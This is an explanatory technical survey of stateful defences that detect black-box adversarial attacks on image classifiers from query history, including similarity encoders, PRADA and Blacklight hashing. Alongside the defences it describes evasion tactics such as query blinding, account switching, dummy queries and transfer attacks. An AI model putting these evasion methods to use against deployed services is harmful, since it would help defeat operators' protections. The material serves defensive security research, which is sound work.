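# Detecting black-box attacks on classifiers from their query history, and the attacks that evade detection

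## Why query-based attacks send many similar inputs

Stateful detection is a defence for machine-learning classifiers that outsiders can use but cannot inspect, such as an image-labelling service on the web. The operator records past inputs and reacts when a new input is too similar to one of them. The defence targets attackers who look for a weak spot in the classifier by sending it thousands of slightly different versions of a single input. Most of the research is on images, with some on text and malware.

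An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, though a person would see no relevant difference. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that recognises a tiger cat in a picture but labels the picture a bus after small changes to the pixel values. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for an original input x if the classifier labels x and x′ differently and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Getting a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) is harder than getting any wrong label (an untargeted attack).

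Two distances are commonly used. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so if values are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets each value change by up to 5% of its range. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. Adding 0.05 to every value moves a 32×32 colour image 2.77 in ℓ2, but moves a 224×224 colour image 19.4, so ℓ2 figures from datasets with different image sizes can't be compared directly.

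How an attacker finds x′ depends on what the attacker can see. Someone with the model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel value to make the wrong answer more likely. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only the service's answers. A score-based (or soft-label) attack uses the probability that the classifier assigns to each class, while a decision-based (or hard-label) attack uses only the final label. Real services often fall in between. For example, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some of the top labels. An operator can make score-based attacks less effective by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels'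 Temporality*), but must still return the label for the service to be useful.

Score-based and decision-based attacks are both query-based, meaning the attacker sends many inputs and uses each answer to choose the next input. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and then sends it to the target.

### Estimating a gradient: NES

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient by querying the classifier. The obvious way is to nudge each pixel value up and down in turn and record how the probability changes. On a 299×299 colour image, that takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient, and the attacker needs many gradients. Ilyas and colleagues reduced the number of queries with natural evolution strategies (NES), an older method for optimising a function without derivatives.

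The attacker starts from the current image x and draws a random pattern u, with one normally distributed number per pixel value. The attacker then sends two queries, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number. If the first earns a higher probability for the target class than the second, u points roughly uphill, and the size of the difference shows how steeply. After n queries, or n/2 such pairs, the estimate is a weighted sum of the patterns:

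g = (1/σn) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P is the probability of the target class. The attacker moves every pixel value a fixed amount in the direction that g indicates, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and begins again from the new image.

Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, n to 50 and the step size to 0.01. Against a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they produced targeted adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 for 99.2 percent of 1,000 images. The median number of queries was 11,550, or about 230 steps at 50 queries per gradient. Each step sends the classifier 50 nearly identical images.

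When the classifier returns only labels, the attacker has no probabilities to compare and must estimate a substitute. Around each probe, the attacker sends 50 more points, each value shifted at random by up to 0.001, and counts how often the classifier returns the target label. The attack also runs in reverse, starting from a picture of the target class and working back towards the original. Estimating one gradient now takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries, and the median number of queries for the attack rose to 2.7 million.

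### Walking along the boundary: the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack is a label-only attack that needs no gradient. It starts from an input that has the wrong label, which may be random noise or, for a targeted attack, any picture of the target class. The attacker then moves this input gradually closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

In each round, the attacker first takes a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original constant, and sends the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step straight towards the original and sends that too. If either step restores the correct label, the attacker discards it and tries again from the previous input. About half of the sideways steps should leave the label wrong, and the attacker shortens them when fewer do. The steps towards the original must also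 shrink as the attacker gets closer to it, and the attack has converged when they approach zero.

The queries are near-duplicates because both moves are small fractions of the remaining distance. If the current image is 5 from the original and the sideways step is 1 percent of that, every proposal lands 0.05 from the current image, and two rejected proposals are about 0.07 apart. Larger steps would produce fewer near-duplicates, but *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that the attack no longer converged when the steps were large enough to escape the paper's detector.

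On one ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million predictions per image for the walk to converge fully, whereas a strong attack with access to the weights used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient computations. An attacker who only needs the change to be invisible can stop far earlier.

Much of the waste lies in the discarded steps, since a rejected proposal also carries information about where the boundary runs. HopSkipJumpAttack, or HSJA, uses that information. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat a cycle of three operations:

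1. The attacker finds the boundary by binary search on the line between the current image and the original, halving the interval with each query.
2. From that boundary point the attacker sends a batch of probes in random directions, 100 in the first round and more later. Each direction counts +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and the average of the signed directions approximates the gradient.
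3. The attacker jumps along this direction, halving the jump until the label is wrong, and returns to the binary search.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, untargeted HSJA reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 from the original image after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 for HSJA and 0.27 for the Boundary Attack.

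HSJA also comes with a mathematical reason for keeping the probes close together. If the probes lie at radius δ around a boundary point, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / 8‖∇S‖²

where d is the number of pixel values, ‖∇S‖ is the steepness of the slope at that point, and L limits how fast the slope can change nearby. A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction. Doubling the radius quadruples the possible error, and the error also grows with the square of d. The authors therefore set δ to the current distance from the original divided by d. HSJA saves queries, then, but packs the ones it does send very tightly.

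### How close the queries lie

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Label-only NES shifts each value by a random amount of up to 0.001, typically about 0.00058. Together, these shifts move the image a Euclidean distance of 0.00058 × √3,072 ≈ 0.032. Chen, Carlini and Wagner measured the same distance.

One detector uses a trained similarity encoder, but a version using plain ℓ2 distance was also tested. That version flags a query if its average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries is below 5.07. The thresholds were chosen so that one in a thousand CIFAR-10 training images would be flagged.

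| Pair of CIFAR-10 inputs | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| HSJA boundary point and a probe, when the point lies 2 from the original | 0.00065 |
| Image and a label-only NES sample, radius 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Image and a score-based NES probe, σ = 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Image before and after one NES step of 0.01 | up to 0.55 |
| Image and a label-only NES sample, radius 0.064 | 2.32 |
| Threshold for the average over 50 neighbours | 5.07 |

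The default NES samples are about 160 times closer than the threshold. The row for radius 0.064 is included because Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that NES still worked reasonably well with its sampling radius enlarged 64 times. Accuracy requires nearby probes, but the default settings place them far closer than the attack needs, so an attacker who knows about the detector can use a larger radius.

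In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues measured how similar consecutive queries are in eight query-based attacks on ImageNet, including both versions of NES, the Boundary Attack and HSJA. (Blacklight is their detector, which compares hashes of short runs of pixels.) The average ℓ2 distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between benign images. They estimated the benign distance from 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, which makes the gap look larger because two random photographs rarely have anything in common. Innocent users can also send similar images, as in Lee and colleagues' example of surveillance video, where one clean frame looks much like the next. The comparison with random pairs doesn't show how well distance separates attack queries from such frames.

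*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) identifies three operations that make a typical attack detectable because they produce near-duplicate queries: estimating a gradient, taking a step and locating the boundary. The table lists these operations with the average number of queries that Li and colleagues recorded for targeted attacks with no detector in place. They stopped each attack at 100,000 queries.

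| Attack | Attacker sees | Operations that produce near-duplicates | Average queries, CIFAR-10 | Average queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | Gradient, step | 12,621 | 11,201 |
| NES, label-only | Label | Gradient, step | 67,126 | 63,492 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Step, boundary | 6,082 | 67,356 |
| HSJA | Label | Gradient, step, boundary | 1,205 | 12,402 |

Label-only NES succeeded on 20 percent of the ImageNet images before the cutoff, the Boundary Attack on 74 percent, and HSJA and score-based NES on 99 percent each.

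Some newer decision-based attacks send less similar inputs. One line of work, starting with RayS, drops the gradient estimate and searches among patterns in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. The attacker flips the direction for a whole block of the image, keeps the flip if it brings the boundary closer, and goes on to smaller blocks. Flipping the direction for half the values of a CIFAR-10 image, at a perturbation size of 0.05, moves the image 3.9 in ℓ2, about seventy times as far as a NES probe. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refines this kind of search for budgets below 100 queries and reports a detection rate of zero for Blacklight. Tight clusters are therefore typical of attacks that estimate gradients or move along a boundary in small steps, but query-based attacks don't have to produce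 them. Lee and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that decision-based attacks need highly similar queries, often tens of thousands of them.

### The parts of a detector and the measures of its success

The idea of detecting attackers by this pattern is almost as old as the attacks. In 2019, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote that a service might treat a large number of similar queries as fraud, and gave this as another reason to design attacks that need fewer queries.

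Feng and colleagues describe every stateful detector as having the same five parts. The classifier is the model that needs protection. A feature extractor turns each incoming query into a compact representation, such as a point computed by a neural network or a set of hash values. The query store holds the representations of past queries, up to a finite capacity. A similarity procedure compares the new representation with the stored ones and returns the distance to the nearest one or the average distance to several of the nearest. The action function determines whether that distance counts as a match, which many papers call a collision, and how to respond.

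The extractor first processes the query, then the similarity procedure compares it with the store, and the detector adds it to the store for later comparisons. If there is no match, the classifier processes the query and the user receives the answer. If there is a match, the system usually refuses the query or bans the account. Dividing the detector into these parts is useful because designs differ in each part, and so do their weaknesses. For example, a good extractor does not help if the attacker can get an empty query store by opening a new account.

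Researchers judge these systems by four measures, given here with Li and colleagues' definitions. The false positive rate is the share of innocent queries that the detector flags. Detection coverage is the share of an attack's queries that it flags. Queries to detection is the number of attack queries answered before the first flag. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce an adversarial example within the perturbation budget and the query limit. When a detector is in place, this rate is measured for an attacker who keeps going while the system refuses every flagged query.

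Li and colleagues also report an attack detection rate, the share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one query before the attacker finishes. This rate alone can make a detector look more effective than it is. In one of their examples, the detector watches each account separately, and the attacker switches to a new account after every ban. The detector flags 6 of the attacker's 328 queries, the first after about 50 queries. The attack counts as detected, but the detector's coverage is 1.8 percent, and the other 322 queries return enough answers for the attacker to complete the adversarial example.

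Success rates also depend on the experimenters' limits on perturbation size and number of queries. Li and colleagues set the perturbation limit at 0.05 for most of their tests because many black-box attacks failed even without a detector at 0.03, the usual limit for attackers with full access to the model. A success rate of zero in their experiments means that no attack succeeded within the perturbation limit and 100,000 queries.

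### Attacks that leave nothing to match

A detector that relies on query history can't catch an attacker who finds the adversarial example without querying the target. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on a substitute model and sends the target only the finished input, so the detector has no similar earlier queries to compare it with. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested such attacks using a substitute trained on the same CIFAR-10 data as the target. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, their two untargeted methods fooled an undefended network in 59 and 74 percent of cases, and a targeted method did so in 19 percent. Both they and Li and colleagues propose combining the detector with a separate defence that trains the classifier to resist transferred examples. An attacker who obtains the model's weights can also avoid detection by doing all the searching offline.

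Stateful detection also misses attackers who will accept any image that the classifier gets wrong. It protects a particular image from small changes, but these attackers don't need to change an image. They can send ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Chen, Carlini and Wagner defended was 92 percent accurate, so such an attacker could expect to succeed after about 13 pictures. No defence against adversarial examples prevents this, and the pictures would be unrelated, so a similarity check would not flag them.

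## Comparing queries with a trained similarity encoder

In model extraction, an attacker sends a classifier many inputs and trains a substitute on the answers, either to stop paying for the original or to prepare transfer attacks on it. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), an early detector that works from query history, tries to recognise such attackers from the distances between the queries on one account. A year later, Chen, Carlini and Wagner published a detector for query-based attacks that also compares distances, but measures them differently and applies a different test.

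### Testing whether distances look normal

The distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to follow much the same pattern. They assumed that an extraction attacker has few real images and makes more by altering the ones already sent, often by a fixed amount. The same distance then recurs, producing a spike in the histogram of distances.

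PRADA checks each account for this in four steps:

1. It takes the classifier's label for the new query and measures the pixel distance (ℓ2) to the nearest stored query with the same label.
2. It adds this distance to the account's list. It also stores the query, unless the distance is more than one standard deviation below the average for the queries already in the store.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it drops the outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower the less normal the distances look.
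4. It raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold.

With its threshold at 0.96, PRADA detected two extraction attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier after 120 and 130 queries. Both attacks start with 100 real images, so PRADA needed only 20 or 30 synthetic images to detect them. A third attack starts with thousands of random images, and PRADA did not detect it until query 5,560. PRADA raised no alarms for the simulated honest customers.

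PRADA had more difficulty with traffic signs. It missed one attack at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90 because the attack altered its images by such a large step that the resulting distances fell within the normal range. A threshold of 0.94 caught the attack but also caused many false alarms for customers who sent successive photographs of the same sign. An attacker with plenty of real images can avoid using synthetic ones. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to an attack that sends photographs from one dataset to a classifier trained on another.

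A more general weakness of the test is that the attacker controls which distances it examines. The attacker can add dummy queries, which don't improve the substitute model but whose distances can fill in the histogram around the spike until it looks normal again. Juuti and colleagues estimated how many dummies an attacker who knows the threshold would need. One attack on the digit classifier makes 1,600 useful queries and would need 14,274 dummies. Across all the attacks they examined, the attacker needs between three and ten dummies for every useful query.

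They got these figures by choosing convenient distances, without making images to match. When they tried to make dummy images from random noise or noisy digits, PRADA still detected the attack. Searching for images that would pass the test became impractical after about 50, because each further one took thousands of attempts. The paper therefore shows only that the dummy attack works in theory.

Spreading the queries over several accounts is easier. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), 400 clients took turns sending a total of 2,500 queries, about six each. PRADA was set to assess a client only after 50 queries, so its detection rate fell to zero.

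### Averaging over the nearest neighbours

Juuti and colleagues suggested that a similar defence might catch attackers who search for adversarial examples. The detector of Chen and colleagues does this by asking whether a new query lies too close to earlier ones. It stores each account's queries as encodings, which are lists of 256 numbers computed by a similarity encoder. When a new query q arrives, the detector encodes it, finds the k nearest encodings in the account's store, and averages the distances to them:

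D(q) = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(q) − E(xᵢ)‖₂

where E is the encoder, x₁ to xₖ are the k nearest stored queries, and k is 50. If D(q) is below the threshold, the query is a match.

Dummy queries help an attacker evade this rule only if there are enough of them to push older queries out of a store of limited size. Otherwise, each dummy either lies further away than the 50 nearest stored queries and changes nothing, or replaces one of them and lowers the average distance.

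### Training the encoder

Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity because it compares each position in one image only with the same position in the other. For example, a 32×32 image might consist of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at nearly every position. The ℓ2 distance between the original and shifted images is about 55, close to the largest possible, although a person would see the same stripes.

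Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could evade a detector based on pixel distance by slightly shifting or rotating the image. Changing the brightness can also work. Adding 0.1 to every value moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 5.5, which exceeds the pixel-based detector's threshold of 5.07. Lee and colleagues describe another method, in which the attacker keeps the important part of the image, possibly moving it, and changes the background.

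The encoder is a small convolutional network. Chen and colleagues first trained it to classify CIFAR-10 images, reaching 76 percent accuracy. They then replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers and continued training on pairs of images. A positive pair, which counts as alike, consists of an image and an altered copy of it. The alterations are shifts, rotations, crops, two kinds of noise, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixel scale. A negative pair, which counts as unlike, consists of two different training images, which may belong to the same class, such as pictures of two different dogs.

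Training minimises a contrastive loss:

L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a positive pair, eⱼ and eₙ are the encodings of a negative pair, and m is a margin. Chen and colleagues found by experiment that m = √10 (about 3.16) gave the best encodings.

The first term is the squared distance between the encodings of two versions of one picture, so reducing it brings them together. An encoder that gave every picture the same encoding would make this term zero, but then every query would match. The second term prevents that by penalising different pictures whose encodings are too close. A negative pair at distance 1 adds 10 − 1 = 9 to the loss, and a pair at distance 3 adds 10 − 9 = 1. Beyond a distance of 3.16 the penalty is zero, so training does not push such pairs further apart.

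The alterations used in training limit what the encoder can recognise. For instance, training never pairs a picture with a copy that has a new background, so the loss does not directly bring their encodings closer together. The operator must also keep the encoder secret, because an attacker with a copy could compute the distances and adjust each query before sending it.

Encodings take up less space than images. An encoding of 256 numbers at 16 bits each needs 512 bytes, whereas a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 bytes at one byte per value. If 256 numbers were still enough for a 224×224 colour image, the encoding would be nearly 300 times smaller than the image. Chen and colleagues considered a user who sends Google Cloud Vision the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours. They calculated that the 10.8 million encodings would fill 5.5 gigabytes and cost 14 cents a month to store at the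 prices of the time. Storing encodings also reduces the privacy risk, because the operator doesn't have to keep users' pictures.

Researchers have since applied learned encoders to model extraction, the problem that PRADA addressed. The 2021 detector SEAT uses one to find accounts that are extracting a model, according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026).

### Choosing the threshold and the number of neighbours

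Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, observe that designers usually pick thresholds by hand, balancing missed attacks against false alarms. Chen and colleagues first set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set (50 of its 50,000 images), then chose the threshold to match.

An implementation in MindSpore (2019), Huawei's machine-learning framework, finds the threshold by computing the average neighbour distance for every training image, sorting the results, and taking the one at the 0.1 percent mark. For the CIFAR-10 encoder with 50 neighbours, Feng and colleagues give a threshold of 1.44, less than half the margin used in training.

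This rate, like the comparison with random pairs in the previous section, is weak evidence about users who send video frames. Chen and colleagues thought a real service might need a lower rate, though they noted that some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples had accepted about 5 percent.

The threshold can be higher when the detector uses more neighbours (k), because an innocent image may have one or two close neighbours among thousands of others but rarely has 50. With only a few neighbours, the detector needs a low threshold to avoid flagging innocent images, and a low threshold lets attackers keep their queries close together without being detected. Chen and colleagues computed the threshold for a range of values of k at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. It rose steeply until k reached about 50 and only slightly after that.

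A larger k also delays detection, because the detector can't flag an account until it has stored k queries. Raising k above 50 would have given attackers more queries before they could be caught, for little gain. Setting k well below 50 would catch them sooner, but Feng and colleagues conclude from the same analysis that it would drastically increase false alarms.

### Unmodified attacks on CIFAR-10

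Chen and colleagues first tested the detector against attackers who did not try to evade it. The classifier returned only labels, and the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong label with a perturbation of at most 0.05 in ℓ∞ norm. The attack continued after each detection, as if the attacker had lost one account and opened another, so the test measured how many times an attack would be detected before it succeeded.

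| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average matches | Queries per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |

The last column is the same for both attacks because both triggered the detector at its maximum rate. In MindSpore's implementation, the detector stores the first k queries without checking them and empties the store after every match, so with k at 50 it can flag at most one query in 51. NES caused 22 times as many matches as the Boundary Attack only because it sent 22 times as many queries.

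An attacker with a single account would lose it at the 51st query, long before finding an adversarial example, but an attacker who can open about 300 accounts will typically succeed with the Boundary Attack. The defence raises the cost of an attack without blocking it, and the added cost depends on the price of replacing a banned account.

Detection also depends on how many queries the attack needs. In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against the same detector: NES, HSJA, the Boundary Attack, QEBA, SurFree and Square. QEBA is a version of HSJA that draws its probes from a smaller set of patterns. SurFree searches random directions for a nearer boundary without estimating a gradient, and Square changes random square patches of the image.

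| Attack | Attacker sees | Wrong label wanted | Average queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | Label | Particular | 1,063 | 21 |
| QEBA | Label | Particular | 948 | 19 |
| NES | Probabilities | Particular | 861 | 18 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Any | 680 | 14 |
| SurFree | Label | Any | 146 | 3 |
| Square | Probabilities | Any | 67 | 2 |

Each attack succeeded at least 98 percent of the time. The query and account counts include about 50 queries and one account used to check beforehand that the detector bans accounts. Feng and colleagues credit the low numbers to better attacks, and SurFree and Square do need very few queries, but part of the drop comes from easier conditions. The Boundary Attack is the same algorithm in both tables, but in 2023 any wrong label counted as success and the budget was in ℓ2. NES could use the classifier's output probabilities.

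The choice of k also matters more when attacks are short. MindSpore's default is 1,000 neighbours, so an operator who keeps it allows each account 1,000 unchecked queries. Five of the six attacks in the table used fewer than 1,000 queries on average.

None of these results shows a benefit from the encoder, because unmodified attacks send queries so close together that pixel distance would catch them too. The encoder helps when the attacker disguises the queries, a tactic called query blinding. In one test, Chen and colleagues changed the brightness of each NES query by a random amount of up to about 0.2. Successful attacks took 24,500 queries on average. The detector flagged 481 of these, or one in 51, with the encoder, but only 60 with pixel distance. With smaller brightness changes, the two versions performed equally well.

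Li and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with five attacks and an attacker who continued after each ban. The detector found its first match after 52 to 54 queries on average, but it flagged only 1.0 to 1.8 percent of all attack queries, and 78 to 100 percent of the attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the small share of flagged queries to the emptying of the store, which they trace to the time that comparisons take. The detector has to measure the distance from each new query to every stored encoding, and they found that the time this took grew in proportion to the size of the store.

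Both retests of the detector used CIFAR-10 because Chen and colleagues had released an encoder only for that dataset. Li and colleagues considered such encoders too complex to train for larger images, but a later detector, AdvQDet, avoids this problem by adapting a large pretrained image model.

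## Comparing queries with hashes and fingerprints

Comparing each new query with every stored one takes too long for a busy service. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare the pixels of one ImageNet picture with those of a million others, using five threads on a six-core server. They also tested Chen and colleagues' encoder-based detector and PRADA, each with a single store of a million CIFAR-10 queries. Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds to check a new query and PRADA took 3.4 seconds, while the classifier took 0.05 seconds to label one.

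Their own detector, Blacklight, which they released in 2020 and published in 2022, compares hashes instead of distances. A hash function turns any input into a value of fixed length, and equal inputs always give equal values. Blacklight computes a fingerprint of 50 hash values for each image, and flags a query if more than half of its values also appear in an earlier query's fingerprint. It involves no training, so the operator can use it on large images as easily as on small ones. Programmers had already used similar fingerprints to find copied source code, spam and malware.

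### From image to fingerprint

A secure hash function gives a completely different value if a single pixel changes, so hashing a whole image would reveal only exact copies. Blacklight instead rounds the pixel values coarsely and hashes many short stretches of the image separately. A small change then leaves most of the hash values as they were. The procedure has six steps:

1. Blacklight adds a secret random number, the salt, to each pixel value and rounds the result to one of a few levels.
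2. It joins the rows of the image into one long sequence.
3. It moves a window of w values along the sequence, p values at a time.
4. It hashes the contents of each window with a one-way function such as SHA-3, adding a second secret salt. One-way means that nobody can feasibly work back from the hash value to the contents.
5. It sorts the hash values by size and keeps the top S as the fingerprint.
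6. It compares the fingerprint with the stored ones, and flags the query if any of them shares more than T hash values with it.

The rounding, or quantization, follows this formula:

Q(x) = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / q⌋

Here x is a pixel value from 0 to 255, s is the salt for that position in the image, q is the quantization step, and the brackets mean rounding down. If q is 50, x is 120 and s is 200, then x + s is 320, which leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 255, and 65/50 rounds down to level 1. If an attacker raises x to 122, the remainder is 67 and the level is still 1. The level changes only when the remainder crosses a multiple of 50 or wraps around at 255. Blacklight uses the rounded image only for the comparison and passes the original to the classifier.

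Without the salt, the boundaries between levels would be the same pixel values at every position, and an attacker who found them could move values just across them. The salt differs from position to position, so the attacker doesn't know which values are near a boundary.

The salt also ties each window to its place in the image. When a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel, its pixel values are combined with different salt values and usually round to different levels, except in areas of flat colour. Without the salt, most windows would just move along the sequence and keep the same hashes. The encoder in the previous section was trained to recognise shifted copies, but Blacklight has no comparable tolerance.

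Keeping only the top S hash values (here, 50) samples the windows. The outputs of a secure hash function look random, so the top values come from windows scattered unpredictably over the image. But the same windows always produce the same hash values, so two near-identical images yield largely the same sample. An attacker without the secret salts can't compute the hash values, so they can't tell which windows are in the sample.

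### What the parameters do

Li and colleagues used the same settings for all their image datasets, apart from the window length. They tested how each parameter affected detection coverage and false alarms.

| Parameter | Meaning | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Width of a quantization level | 50 | More attack queries match, but false alarms pass 0.1% as q nears 100 |
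| w | Values in each window | 20 or 50 | Fewer false alarms, but fewer attack queries match |
| p | Distance between window starts | 1 | Less hashing, with little effect on detection while p is below w |
| S | Hash values kept | 50 | More storage and more comparisons; values below 20 raise false alarms |
| T | Hash values that two fingerprints may share without a match | 25 | Fewer false alarms, but fewer attack queries match |

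Coverage climbed quickly as q rose from 1 to 50 and then levelled off for every attack except the Boundary Attack. The longer window of 50 values is used for ImageNet because its images are larger. It is also used for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, because many digits are black in the same places, and short windows in those places would give the same hash values for different digits. A longer window is more likely to include part of the digit.

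A CIFAR-10 image shows how the numbers fit together. It has 3,072 values, and the number of windows is

N = (3,072 − w + p) / p

which is 3,053 for w = 20 and p = 1. Each value lies in at most 20 windows. Changing one value therefore alters at most 0.7 percent of the windows, and on average it replaces less than one of the 50 hash values in the fingerprint. Blacklight needs 26 common values to report a match, so an attacker who changes a few pixels at a time has no chance of avoiding one.

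An attacker who spreads the changes out can affect every window by changing every twentieth value, 153 in all, which leaves 95 percent of the image unchanged. But each change must be large enough to move the value to another level when it is rounded. Only a change of at least 50 on the 255-point scale is certain to do so, whatever the salt. That is about 0.2 of the full range, four times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attacker may exceed the budget while searching, because only the finished adversarial example has to respect it, but large changes make the classifier's answers less useful for the search. A later section covers guided transformations, an attack that places changes in this way, along with the other disguises.

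### The probability of a match

How much must two images differ before Blacklight no longer matches them? In an early version of the Blacklight paper, Li and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the probability of a match. Suppose each image has N hash values, and D of them differ between the two images. The upper bound is

P(match) ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S)

where the sum runs over k from T + 1 to S, or to N − D if that is smaller. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

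This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from an urn without replacement. The urn holds N balls, N − D white (common to both images) and D black (different). The formula gives the probability that more than T of the S balls drawn are white.

The true probability can be lower because the formula assumes that both fingerprints contain the same common hash values whenever possible, but a new hash value may push a common one out of only one fingerprint. Li and colleagues measured match rates for innocent and attack queries on CIFAR-10 and found them close to the formula's upper bound.

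The derivation assumes that hash values are independent and evenly distributed over a very large range, which is a fair description of SHA-3 when the windows differ. But it takes D as given. The fraction of windows that two innocent photographs share depends on the photographs, so the operator has to measure it.

With N = 3,053, S = 50 and T = 25, the bound falls steeply around the point where half the windows differ:

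| Windows that differ | Upper bound on the probability of a match |
|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 1 |
| 30% | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 70% | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 90% | About 5 in 100 trillion |

These figures apply to a single pair of images, but Blacklight compares a new query with all the stored images. If 80 percent of the windows differ, the bound for one pair is about 4 in 10 million. With a million stored images that all differ from the query by that much, the probability of at least one false match could be as high as 0.4. The false alarm rate therefore depends more on the most similar innocent images in the store than on typical ones, so the published version of the paper uses the smallest difference between innocent queries in its estimate.

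### What counts as similar

The quantization formula can give an estimate of D for a given attack. With q = 50, there are six boundaries between levels, counting the point where values wrap around. If the salted values are spread evenly, a small change of d on the 255-point scale alters a value's level with probability 6d/255, as long as d is below 5. A window keeps its hash value only if all 20 of its values keep their levels, so about (1 − 6d/255)²⁰ of the windows keep theirs. At the full budget of 0.05, d is 12.75, so the ranges of values that cross each boundary overlap, and 27 percent of the values change level.

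The following table applies these estimates to CIFAR-10. A NES pair is the current image plus and minus one random pattern.

| Difference between two queries | ℓ2 distance | Windows that differ | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two queries of a NES pair, σ = 0.001 | 0.11 | 17% | Almost 1 |
| Every value changes by 0.0057 | 0.32 | 50% | Below one half |
| Every value changes by 0.01, as in one NES step | 0.55 | 71% | Below 1% |
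| Every value changes by 0.05 | 2.77 | 99.8% | Almost 0 |
| Eight of the 32 rows change by 0.25 | 6.9 | 26% | Almost 1 |

The last row has the largest ℓ2 distance but still produces a match, because three quarters of the image is unchanged. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 distance twelve times smaller but produces no match. Blacklight therefore measures similarity by the share of the image that stays the same after rounding, which can give very different results from ℓ2 distance.

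For changes spread over the whole image, Blacklight also requires a much closer match than the pixel-distance detector that Chen and colleagues tested. Their threshold was a distance of 5.07, whereas Blacklight stops matching images changed this way at about 0.3. A finished adversarial example that uses the whole budget of 0.05 at every pixel would not match the original picture, so detection depends on the queries that the attacker sends while constructing it.

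After each step of an NES attack, the first query differs from the stored ones in about 71 percent of its windows and will normally pass. The other queries for the same gradient are very close to the first and match it. The original attack used 50 queries per gradient, so 49 of them, or 98 percent, would match. Li and colleagues measured a detection coverage of 98.3 percent for score-based NES on CIFAR-10. If all flagged queries go unanswered, the attacker gets roughly one answer per gradient, which isn't enough to estimate it.

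### Finding a match in a large store

Blacklight stores each query in a hash table under each of its 50 hash values, so it can go straight to the earlier queries that contain a given value instead of comparing fingerprints one by one. When a new query arrives, Blacklight looks up its 50 hash values and counts how many of the lookups return each earlier query. If 31 lookups return the same earlier query, the two fingerprints share 31 hash values, which is more than T, and the new query is a match.

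Each query takes 50 lookups, however many queries the store holds. The time also depends on the length of the lists, which are short as long as unrelated images rarely share a window. Li and colleagues found that the time per query stayed flat for stores of up to a million fingerprints. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on a desktop processor, or 8 to 16 percent of the time the classifier took on a graphics card.

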